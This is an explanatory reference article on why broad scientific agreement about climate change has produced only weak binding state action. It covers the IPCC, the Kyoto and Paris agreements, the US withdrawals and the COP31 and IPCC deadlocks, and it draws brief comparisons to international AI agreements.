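# Climate change as a case of scientific agreement without binding state action, and what it implies for agreements on AI

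## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Climate change is the warming of the Earth caused by gases people add to the air, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have negotiated about it at the United Nations for more than three decades. Their founding treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. According to Somini Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*, 198 countries have approved or ratified it. Its members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and have concluded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 under it. Over the same period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988, has attributed the warming to human activity with steadily increasing confidence.

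Negotiators have not produced a treaty that holds the largest emitters to deep cuts. In November 2026 their latest summit, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, closed almost fifty hours late without even a joint political statement. The main quarrel, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), was over whether to repeat a commitment from COP28 in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels. Warming itself was not in dispute, and the drafters had already written that temperatures would overshoot 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the limit that the Paris Agreement's members had set as a goal. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, lamented the lack of consensus in the room and added that there was "no ambiguity in the science", as Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reported. Delegates did settle 36 agenda items,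 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

Scientists broadly agree on the cause of climate change, but states have accepted only weak obligations to remove that cause. No single disaster has forced them to do more. Floods, fires and heatwaves come every year, and each time people argue about how much of the damage warming caused. The rest of this reference tries to determine whether the lack of a decisive disaster explains the weak obligations or merely accompanies them, first for climate and then for agreements on artificial intelligence.

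### Why the harm is hard to see

*Legible harm* is damage that people can see, date and trace to a cause without expert help. *Diffuse harm* is damage spread thinly over many people, places and years. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant is a good example of legible harm, because it happened on 26 April 1986 and can be traced to one reactor and the people who built and ran it. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from a newsletter on AI, describes how that accident and the earlier one at Three Mile Island came to dominate public discussion of nuclear power. But the harm from Chernobyl was only partly legible, because the later cancers are scattered among millions of people, some of whom would have had cancer anyway. Estimates of how many cancers it caused still differ widely.

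Warming resembles the cancers more than the explosion, partly because carbon dioxide accumulates. It stays in the air for more than a century, scientists at the Global Carbon Project told the Associated Press (*Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026), so the planet responds to the total that has built up and hardly at all to what any one country emitted last year. Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told the agency that global emissions need to fall by 5% a year. If every government managed that next year, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would still rise, just as a bath keeps filling when the tap is turned down a little, and nobody could see a difference outside. Accumulation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The United States has emitted more than 480 billion tons since 1850, nearly a quarter of the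 historical total, and much of that came from people long dead.

The delay between emissions and their effects adds to the difficulty. The oceans absorb most of the extra heat and warm slowly, and ice sheets respond even more slowly, so sea level keeps rising for centuries after the emissions that caused it. The US exit from the Paris Agreement is an example of the political problem this creates. *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (News, 2026) reports that the United States, the second-largest emitter, left on 27 January 2026, and that UN estimates put the effect at an additional 0.1°C of warming. The same estimates project 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century on current policies. Climate researchers say a tenth of a degree matters when it affects the whole planet, but no one will be able to identify the day it arrived.

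Each event also has several causes. Warmer air holds more moisture, which can make rain heavier, but a flood may also depend on blocked drains or houses on a flood plain. Scientists can estimate how much likelier warming made a given flood by comparing the world as it is with a modelled world without the emissions. The result is a probability that takes experts to produce, whereas people can recognise legible harm without expert help. Heat deaths show that harm can be concentrated and still illegible: hundreds of people may die in one city in one week, while the death certificates list heart failure.

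A *threshold* is a level of emissions or warming beyond which damage rises sharply. Second Thoughts argues that no particular temperature separates safety from disaster, and that targets such as 1.5°C or 2°C are rallying cries. Others put more weight on tipping points. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, gave the Associated Press the example of coral reef loss, which is irreversible. Both views can be right, since a reef may have a threshold while total damage across the planet rises fairly smoothly. Nobody can say in advance exactly where thresholds lie, which is a problem for diplomacy.

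Climate damage is diffuse on average, but for low-lying islands the rising sea is close to legible. Vanuatu led the campaign that took climate obligations to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, and the Marshall Islands objected to the weak draft in Antalya. These states may have acted because they can see the damage, but small islands also emit almost nothing, so strict rules would cost them very little. The pattern fits both explanations equally well.

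*The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that, as the judges read the law, states have a duty to prevent significant harm even though warming has many scattered sources, and even an activity that is insignificant on its own can trigger that duty. The law can therefore apply to diffuse harm. Whether governments then act is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as a binding rule.

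### Three meanings of "bind"

Shortly before the 2015 Paris conference, US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the coming agreement would "definitely not be a treaty". French President François Hollande replied that without legal force there would be no accord, because nobody could verify or control the commitments. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2015) shows that the two men were partly talking about different things. Kerry may have meant "treaty" in the narrow American sense of an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. Hollande assumed that verification requires legal force, but states can closely monitor a promise that has none.

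**Legal obligation.** A commitment is *legally binding* if it creates an obligation under international law, whether or not anyone enforces it. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) separates legal force from enforcement, from the power of courts to apply a rule, and from precision, since a binding rule can be vague and a non-binding one exact. Legal force then consists of a shared sense among officials that the rule requires compliance. A treaty can also be binding as a whole while its most important provision is optional. The UNFCCC is a legally binding treaty, but its emissions target for developed countries is worded as an "aim", so a country could miss the target without breaking the law.

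**Compliance** means that a state does what its commitment says, for whatever reason. In the 1990s the states of the former Soviet Union complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories no longer produced the pollution that the treaties limited. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives this example and also describes the international whaling quotas. For most of their history, these quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch, and compliance on paper was nearly perfect. Governments write the rules that they will later have to obey, so they can have a good compliance record by asking little of themselves.

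An agreement's **effectiveness** is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Raustiala's example is the speed limit, which slows drivers down even though most of them break it. Montana came close to testing this when it replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonableness". In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Many of the fast drivers came from out of state, perhaps drawn by the new rule, so the increase does not isolate the old limit's effect on Montana's own drivers, but it is still better evidence of effectiveness than a count of speeding tickets.

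People on opposite sides of the climate debate confuse compliance with effectiveness. High compliance does not prove that a treaty works. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that sceptics of international law use the same suspect reasoning in reverse when they infer from broken rules that the rules had no effect.

Bodansky's primer treats a treaty's effectiveness as a function of how ambitious its commitments are, how many states take part, and how far they comply. He gives no formula, but multiplying the three shows the trade-off. Suppose a treaty covers a quarter of world emissions (about the share under Kyoto's targets when it took effect), requires a 20% cut, and gets full compliance. World emissions fall by 0.25 × 0.20 × 1, or 5%. If a looser treaty covers 90% of emissions and calls for a 10% cut, but states deliver only two-thirds of that, world emissions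 fall by 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.67, or about 6%. All the figures except Kyoto's share are invented, and both calculations assume that no state would have cut emissions without a treaty. They illustrate how legal force could improve compliance and still reduce the total cut, if it leads states to stay out or promise less. Bodansky considers it plausible, but so far undemonstrated, that legal force improves compliance.

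This makes the climate record hard to interpret. Global emissions have kept rising each year under the voluntary pledges of the Paris Agreement, the Associated Press noted. *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (Sunday Times, 2025) reports that scientists also say national commitments have significantly lowered projected warming, though not by enough to stay within 1.5°C. Neither observation shows how effective the agreement has been, because emissions might have risen faster without it, and projections might have improved anyway as clean technology became cheaper. Second Thoughts puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at roughly 400 times today's. Anyone who says that the Paris Agreement "does not bind" should therefore specify which of the three meanings they intend, since it clearly creates some legal duties, but its effect on what states do is much harder to establish.

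The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows that legal force can do little to keep a state in a treaty it wants to leave. Under President Biden, the United States had promised to cut its emissions by 61% to 66% by 2035. President Trump's administration gave notice, waited the required year, and left without breaking any withdrawal rule. A separate exit from the UNFCCC is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Foster notes that the duty to prevent significant harm still applies to the United States outside the treaties because it belongs to customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to all states. However, the court opinion explaining this is only advisory.

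### Ten dates

The treaty dates come from Bodansky, except for the date the Paris Agreement entered into force, which comes from The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The date of the court's opinion comes from IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025).

- 1979: first World Climate Conference
- 1988: founding of the IPCC
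- 9 May 1992: adoption of the UNFCCC (in force 21 March 1994)
- 1995: COP1, Berlin
- 11 December 1997: adoption of the Kyoto Protocol (in force 16 February 2005)
- 12 December 2015: adoption of the Paris Agreement (in force November 2016)
- 2023: first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement
- 23 July 2025: advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice
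- 27 January 2026: US exit from the Paris Agreement
- 22 November 2026: end of COP31, with no overarching decision

### Why the case comes up in debates about AI

People who want international agreements on AI look to climate because it is the best-known case of experts warning early and states moving slowly. Perlo (2025) wrote *After Paris* just after an AI summit in Paris whose closing declaration the United States and Britain declined to sign. He took the climate talks as a warning, since governments needed twenty-one UN climate conferences (COPs) to reach the Paris Agreement, and he urged them to begin drafting binding AI rules before scientists agree on the risks. He granted that the parallel is loose, because a few countries control *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whereas every country emits. Second Thoughts treats the same history as encouraging,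 citing cheap solar power and decades of patient organising. It makes an exception for *loss of control*, an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop, because there may be a threshold and nobody knows where it is. Perlo judges progress mostly by binding commitments and emissions, and Second Thoughts mostly by changes in technology and policy, which partly explains why they draw such different lessons.

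There are four competing explanations of the climate record. The first, *illegible harm*, is that climate damage is too gradual, diffuse and easy to dispute to force governments to act. The second, *free-riding*, is that each state benefits from other states' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so each does too little even when the danger is plain. The third, *organised opposition*, is that industries with much to lose, and their political allies, block action inside countries regardless of what diplomats want to sign. Finally, some scholars reject part of the puzzle and argue that *the regime works without binding*, because reviews, reputation and repeated pledges change behaviour over time.

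All four explanations could be partly true at once. Their predictions would differ most clearly after a single catastrophe that every government blamed on warming, which has not yet happened. Under the illegible-harm explanation, we would expect a serious treaty to follow, but under the free-riding explanation, each government would still have reason to wait for the others to pay.

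## What the IPCC settled and what governments still contest

Governments share a written account of why the planet is warming, because they approve it sentence by sentence through the IPCC. The panel grew out of a series of scientific conferences in the 1980s and has 195 member states. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its authors write an assessment of what other scientists have published.

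### How an assessment is made

Governments first approve an outline of chapters and topics, as Ben Orlove, a lead author of a 2019 IPCC report, explained in Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse*. Governments and scientific organisations then nominate experts, and the Bureau, a committee of scientists elected by governments, picks the authors. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) offers the IPCC as a model to AI researchers and describes how the Bureau balances expertise against geography, gender and discipline. The authors are volunteers, 664 of them for the seventh assessment. Their three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and how to adapt to them, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions).

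Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the third, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Delegates then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. They accept the underlying chapters, which run to thousands of pages, without rewriting them, and the authors can refuse any wording in the summary that the chapters do not support.

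Governments can bargain hard over the wording of an IPCC summary. At the 2018 session on the special report about 1.5°C, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change and Saudi Arabia pushed back, Quartz reported. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the central finding on how fast carbon pollution must fall, but accepted the same numbers in a chart. The meeting ran two days over schedule. Government approval makes the summary more cautious, so the chapters better reflect the scientists' own emphasis. But once approved, the findings count as facts that all governments recognise, as the German news agency dpa explained in *Klimawandel* (2026).

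IPCC authors discuss their disagreements rather than vote on them, and they express any remaining doubt in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. They also rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

### Six statements on human influence

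The fixed terms let readers follow one finding through all six completed assessments. The dates below are for the physical science reports and come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next ones.

| Report | Statement on human influence | Negotiation that followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Warming so far is "of the same magnitude as natural climate variability" | UNFCCC, 1992 |
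| December 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| January 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Marrakesh rules for carrying out Kyoto, 2001 |
| February 2007 | The same claim, for warming since the mid-20th century, is now "very likely" | Bali talks on a successor to Kyoto, 2007 |
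| September 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| August 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | First global stocktake, 2023 |

In 1990 the IPCC was already certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect and would warm the surface. The uncertainty in the 1990 entry is about detection, because the IPCC could not yet pick out the human signal in the temperature record and expected a clear detection to take a decade or more. Later reports added proof that the warming had begun and an estimate of how much of it people had caused.

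A report that came before a treaty did not necessarily cause it. The link is best documented for the last two rows. Carbon Brief credits the fifth assessment with informing the temperature goals in the Paris Agreement. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, recalled that IPCC authors attended the stocktake workshops and objected when countries made claims that the reports contradicted. But states adopted their founding treaty in 1992, when the evidence of human influence was at its weakest, so scientific certainty cannot have been their only reason for acting.

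### Counting agreement outside the panel

Selected authors write the IPCC's text and diplomats review it, so it cannot show how far scientists in general agree. Several teams have tried to measure that by counting papers. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli, Green and colleagues, 2013) covered 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers sorted them by whether they endorsed the claim that humans are causing warming. About 66% took no position, 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were unsure. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed the claim.

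Critics objected to leaving out two-thirds of the sample. Cook's team had a partial answer, because they had also asked scientists to rate their own full papers. In those ratings, the share of papers taking no position fell to about 36%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. But only 14% of the scientists replied, and they may have been the ones who cared most.

A second complaint is that an abstract could count as an endorsement merely by implying that human emissions warm the planet. Legates, Soon, Briggs and colleagues (2015) made this point in *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*, and found only 41 abstracts in the whole set that explicitly attributed most of the warming to people. They are right about what the 97% measures, but their own figure is a poor measure of disagreement, since it counts a paper on coral disease that never raises the question as a failure to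 agree. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, argued that the volunteers had rated inconsistently and put the figure nearer 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied some 300 papers rejecting the consensus, which nobody had found. Tol himself accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*, repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 as unrelated to climate, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. Agreement is 99.85% if papers that take no position are counted as agreeing, and a little over 99.5% if they are excluded, as they were by Cook's team. They then searched the full set for phrases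 that sceptics favour, such as "cosmic rays", read the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical, and found 28 that were.

Counts of published papers can show that dissent is rare, which undermines the campaigns that companies funded to make scientists look divided. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report is a better source on how much of the warming humans caused, which paper counts cannot measure. It puts human-caused warming by 2010–2019 at about 1.07°C, practically all of the warming observed.

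### Agreed findings, open questions and value judgements

The cause and direction of warming are as settled as findings in this field get. The amount still to come is less certain, even for a known quantity of emissions. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which still leaves a large difference in how much the planet could warm this century.

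Local damage is even harder to establish. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* divides the inhabited world into 45 regions and finds that extreme heat has increased in 41 of them, heavy rain in 19, and the kind of drought that harms crops and ecosystems in 12. In most of the other regions, the trend in rain or drought is unclear because records are short or studies conflict. Experts are sure about the global average but much less sure about a particular valley, which is part of why the harm is illegible, as described earlier. Tipping points are the least certain of all. The report gives only medium confidence that the Atlantic current that carries heat to northern Europe will not collapse before 2100.

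More research would narrow these gaps, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should pay. The UNFCCC commits states to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate what two degrees of warming would do to a reef, but whether losing it counts as dangerous is a political judgment. The IPCC's rules therefore require its reports to be neutral on policy.

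In practice, the scientific questions are hard to separate from the political ones. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, the scientist who represents India at the IPCC, objected in the Reuters feature *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that the models behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios neglect rich countries' historical emissions and poor countries' need to develop. A scenario that looks like a technical result can therefore contain an answer to who should cut emissions first. India says the countries that grew rich on fossil fuels should, while some of those countries want China and India to make ambitious cuts too.

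### The quarrel over the seventh assessment

Approving an IPCC publication schedule typically used to take "a matter of minutes", said Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of the physical science group. In each of the first six cycles, governments settled the dates within two years of starting. Since the seventh cycle began in July 2023, they have failed six times to agree on a schedule, in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026.

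Governments disagree about whether the reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at COP33 in November 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four options still under discussion in Addis Ababa, all of which put the physical science report in April or May 2028. The schedule closest to the scientific co-chairs' proposal has the other two reports follow by September 2028, while the one that Saudi Arabia and India favour moves the impacts report to April 2029 and the mitigation report to July 2029. So even the governments that want delay accept publishing the evidence on causes before the summit, but they want to hold back the impacts and mitigation reports, which bear on money and national targets.

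Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists the states that backed 2029 in Addis Ababa as Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. Five of the eight are large exporters of oil or gas. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that describing the dispute as a confrontation with oil producers was a "deliberate misrepresentation", and argued that tying the assessments to a negotiating calendar threatens the panel's independence. Saudi Arabia has called it improper to compress the work to suit an outside timetable. India argues that scientists in developing countries need time to take part properly. Kenya, which also wants a slower schedule, similarly says that its researchers struggle to get studies published before the cut-off date and that some cannot take leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work.

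The procedural objection has some basis. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the later dates, notes that a task group set up after a 2017 meeting to align the two cycles also ended in deadlock. Under its rules, however, the IPCC should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible.

The argument about capacity is harder to judge, because the countries with the least capacity mostly reject the delay. In February 2025 the 45 Least Developed Countries said that people in the developing world had nothing to gain from restricted access to the science, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. In Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested that the reports could arrive on time if reviews did not overlap and poorer countries got more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic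 of Congo took similar positions. Lack of capacity therefore explains Kenya's stance better than Saudi Arabia's. Kari de Pryck, who studies environmental politics at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that the comments on inclusivity were still legitimate.

The panel tries to decide by consensus, so governments that want the 2029 schedule can get much of what they want by withholding agreement. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the competing schedules begin to diverge during 2027 and that he needed a decision by the end of 2026. In Addis Ababa, the contact group meant to find a compromise did not work beyond its allotted hours until the second-to-last day. UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* reports that Skea suspended the session on 16 October, after some delegates from small islands and developing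 countries had left to catch their flights. Delegations from such countries had also missed the final decisions in Hangzhou, where the meeting overran by more than 30 hours.

Timely reports might not change much. Matti Goldberg of the Woodwell Climate Research Center, formerly of the UNFCCC secretariat, told Carbon Brief that countries would face much higher pressure to be ambitious with the reports, but that their basic calculations of interest would stay the same. Without the IPCC, governments could also cite the UN Environment Programme or the International Energy Agency, though Hare worries that other "so-called science" would fill the space.

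### The American exit and the money

In January 2024 the United States led the push for a faster IPCC schedule, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. In February 2025 the Trump administration halted the participation of US scientists and skipped the panel's Hangzhou meeting, and in January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from both the panel and the UNFCCC. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the organisations it was leaving as redundant, wasteful, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty, the Associated Press reported. Rubio's reasons did not concern the cause of warming, but President Trump does dispute it, and told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". American delegates had approved the word "unequivocal" four years earlier, so a government's consent to an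 IPCC summary evidently does not commit its successors.

The panel depends on voluntary contributions, much of which pay for scientists from developing countries to attend. The United States gave about $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing in the first half of 2025, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*. *IPCC* (Douglas, 2026), an article for a German group that rejects mainstream climate science, cites the panel's secretariat as reporting an income of 3.5 million Swiss francs a year against a need of at least 5.8 million. If those figures are right, the lost American money would cover somewhat less than two-thirds of the gap, and other governments are also falling short. The shortage also weakens the strongest argument for delay. Delegates in Addis Ababa discussed paying for a second representative from each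 developing country, which could have raised the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, but they adopted neither that proposal nor any budget.

Governments met again online in early December. Those seeking later reports first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, a French diplomatic source said in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. They gave way when China joined the majority, and the meeting approved about 10 million francs. It postponed the decision on the report dates until a session in Singapore in March 2027. The panel announced that its work could continue. Vautard called this "misleading" because the conditions would be very difficult, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

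## What Kyoto and Paris required and what followed

Negotiators have tried two ways of getting countries to cut emissions under the UNFCCC. At Kyoto in 1997, they set a legally binding emissions target for each rich country, and they later added a penalty for missing it. At Paris in 2015, they required every country to set its own target but did not require countries to meet them.

### Kyoto's targets and the penalty for missing them

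The Kyoto Protocol set targets for 38 industrialised countries and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. Together they were to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012. They negotiated the individual targets. The Europeans promised cuts of 8%, the United States 7%, and Canada and Japan 6%, while Australia was allowed an 8% increase. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, which was easy because much of their industry had since collapsed. China, India and the rest of the developing world had no targets. A country exceeding its target could buy spare allowances from another country with a target, or pay for projects that cut emissions in poorer countries and count the reductions toward its own target.

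The Marrakesh rules of 2001 set the penalty and created a committee with a ten-member enforcement branch. Once experts had checked the final accounts, each country had 100 days to buy any allowances it still lacked. If it remained short, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. A country that was allowed 2,500 million tonnes over the five years and emitted 2,600 million would start the next period 130 million tonnes down. It would also have to write a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances until the branch was satisfied. The extra 30% is a kind of interest, about 5.4% a year over a five-year period, so that countries would gain little by delaying their cuts.

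The deduction only hurt a country that accepted a target for the next period. Countries negotiated their own targets, so one facing a deduction could hold out for an allowance big enough to cancel it, or refuse a target altogether. The deduction's legal basis was also weak, because Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any penalty with binding consequences and the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision in 2005. Above all, any party could leave on one year's notice.

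The enforcement branch did have some success with emissions reporting. In 2008 it suspended Greece from trading allowances because of flaws in its inventory, the annual count of a country's emissions, and it later suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania on similar grounds. Greece fixed its inventory and regained its trading rights. Suspension works on a government that wants to stay in the system and trade.

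### The United States and Canada

On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd–Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that set new limits for rich countries without scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Kyoto set no such commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Because the United States never ratified the Protocol, it owed no cuts and the enforcement branch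 had no authority over it.

The American absence also weakened the treaty for everyone else. The Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so without it nearly all the others had to ratify. Japan, Canada and Russia used this to win generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, and the Protocol took effect only after Russia ratified it in late 2004.

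Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. By 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, though it had promised to cut them to 6% below that level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and estimated that buying the missing allowances would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended and long before anyone could compile the final accounts. Canada was the only country that faced a large deduction for missing its target, and it avoided the deduction by withdrawing under the treaty's exit rule.

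Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Protocol but took no targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment containing the second-period targets did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, because too few governments had ratified it earlier.

### Did Kyoto lower emissions?

All 36 countries that remained bound by their first-period targets complied. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined their final accounts and found that nine had emitted more than their limit and made up the difference with purchased allowances or credits. Together, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Most of that gap came from the industrial collapse in the former Soviet bloc, and the 2008 financial crisis added to it.

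To measure effectiveness, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without a treaty. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, followed 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and compared changes in those that took on a target with changes in those that did not. A plain comparison could mislead, because governments that already planned to cut emissions may have been keener to ratify. They therefore looked for something that goes along with ratifying Kyoto but should have no effect of its own on emissions, and chose membership of the International Criminal Court. Governments that like joining multilateral treaties tend to join both. (One can object that such governments may also like climate policy for its own sake, in which case the trick only partly works.)

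Aichele and Felbermayr measured emissions in two ways. Domestic emissions are those released inside a country, and Kyoto limited only these. A country's carbon footprint covers the emissions from making whatever its people consume, wherever it is made, so a German who buys something made of Chinese steel adds to Germany's footprint and to China's domestic emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, left its footprint unchanged, and raised the ratio of imported to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

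Economists call this shift carbon leakage. The same two economists tested for it directly in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), using industry-level trade between pairs of countries. For countries with targets, the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets rose by around 8%, and those imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

These results should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the data end in 2007, a year before the limits applied, so they reflect what governments and firms did after ratifying and in anticipation of the limits. Second, China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, around the time most of the countries with targets ratified, so European imports from China would have risen sharply anyway. Statistical controls can remove only part of that increase.

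Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, reached a more favorable conclusion, estimating that countries with targets emitted about 7% less on average than they would have without the treaty. She combined countries without targets into a comparison for each country with one, matched on emissions trends before the treaty, and took the later gap in emissions as Kyoto's effect. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, had used a related method on the largest emitters with targets, one country at a time, and found hardly any sign of an effect. Maamoun attributes part of the difference to her treating the agreement as a collective effort. Averaging over many countries can reveal a small effect that noise hides in each country's data.

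Her 7% matches the 2012 figure for domestic emissions, so the two studies differ mainly on what happened abroad, which she did not measure. Leakage may even inflate her estimate. If a steelworks moves from a country with a target to one of the countries that make up its twin, emissions fall in the first and rise in the second, and both changes widen the gap between the country and its twin.

If the 7% reduction is right and no emissions shifted to countries without targets, world emissions were a little under 2% lower than they would have been, because the countries with targets produced about a quarter of the total. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), so at best Kyoto offset roughly one year of growth.

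### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Under the Paris Agreement, every party must prepare and submit a national pledge, or NDC, and submit a new one every five years. It must regularly report on its emissions and progress, and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its pledge. Developed countries must also provide climate finance to developing ones. All of these duties are legally binding, but no party is obliged to reach the target in its pledge.

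The drafters chose their verbs carefully. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts. That wording would have created a legal duty, and the agreement would probably have needed Senate approval. The French presidency changed the word to "should" as a technical correction, the secretariat read it out with a list of minor edits, and the conference adopted the agreement.

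The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has twelve members, and Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a party has failed to submit a pledge or a report. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the document is missing. It cannot judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough or whether the country met it.

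Governments have been slow even to submit their pledges. The latest ones, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. By the end of that September only 60 parties had submitted or announced one, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch environmental assessment agency. National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026) gives the UNFCCC's later count of 127 new pledges by 31 August 2026, which cover 154 parties because the EU files a single pledge for itself and its 27 members. The agreement has 194 parties, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*, so eighteen months after the deadline about 40 had still not submitted a pledge, which is the main thing the agreement obliges them to do.

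### What the International Court of Justice added

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on climate. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They addressed the general duty to prevent significant harm, described earlier, and interpreted the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had.

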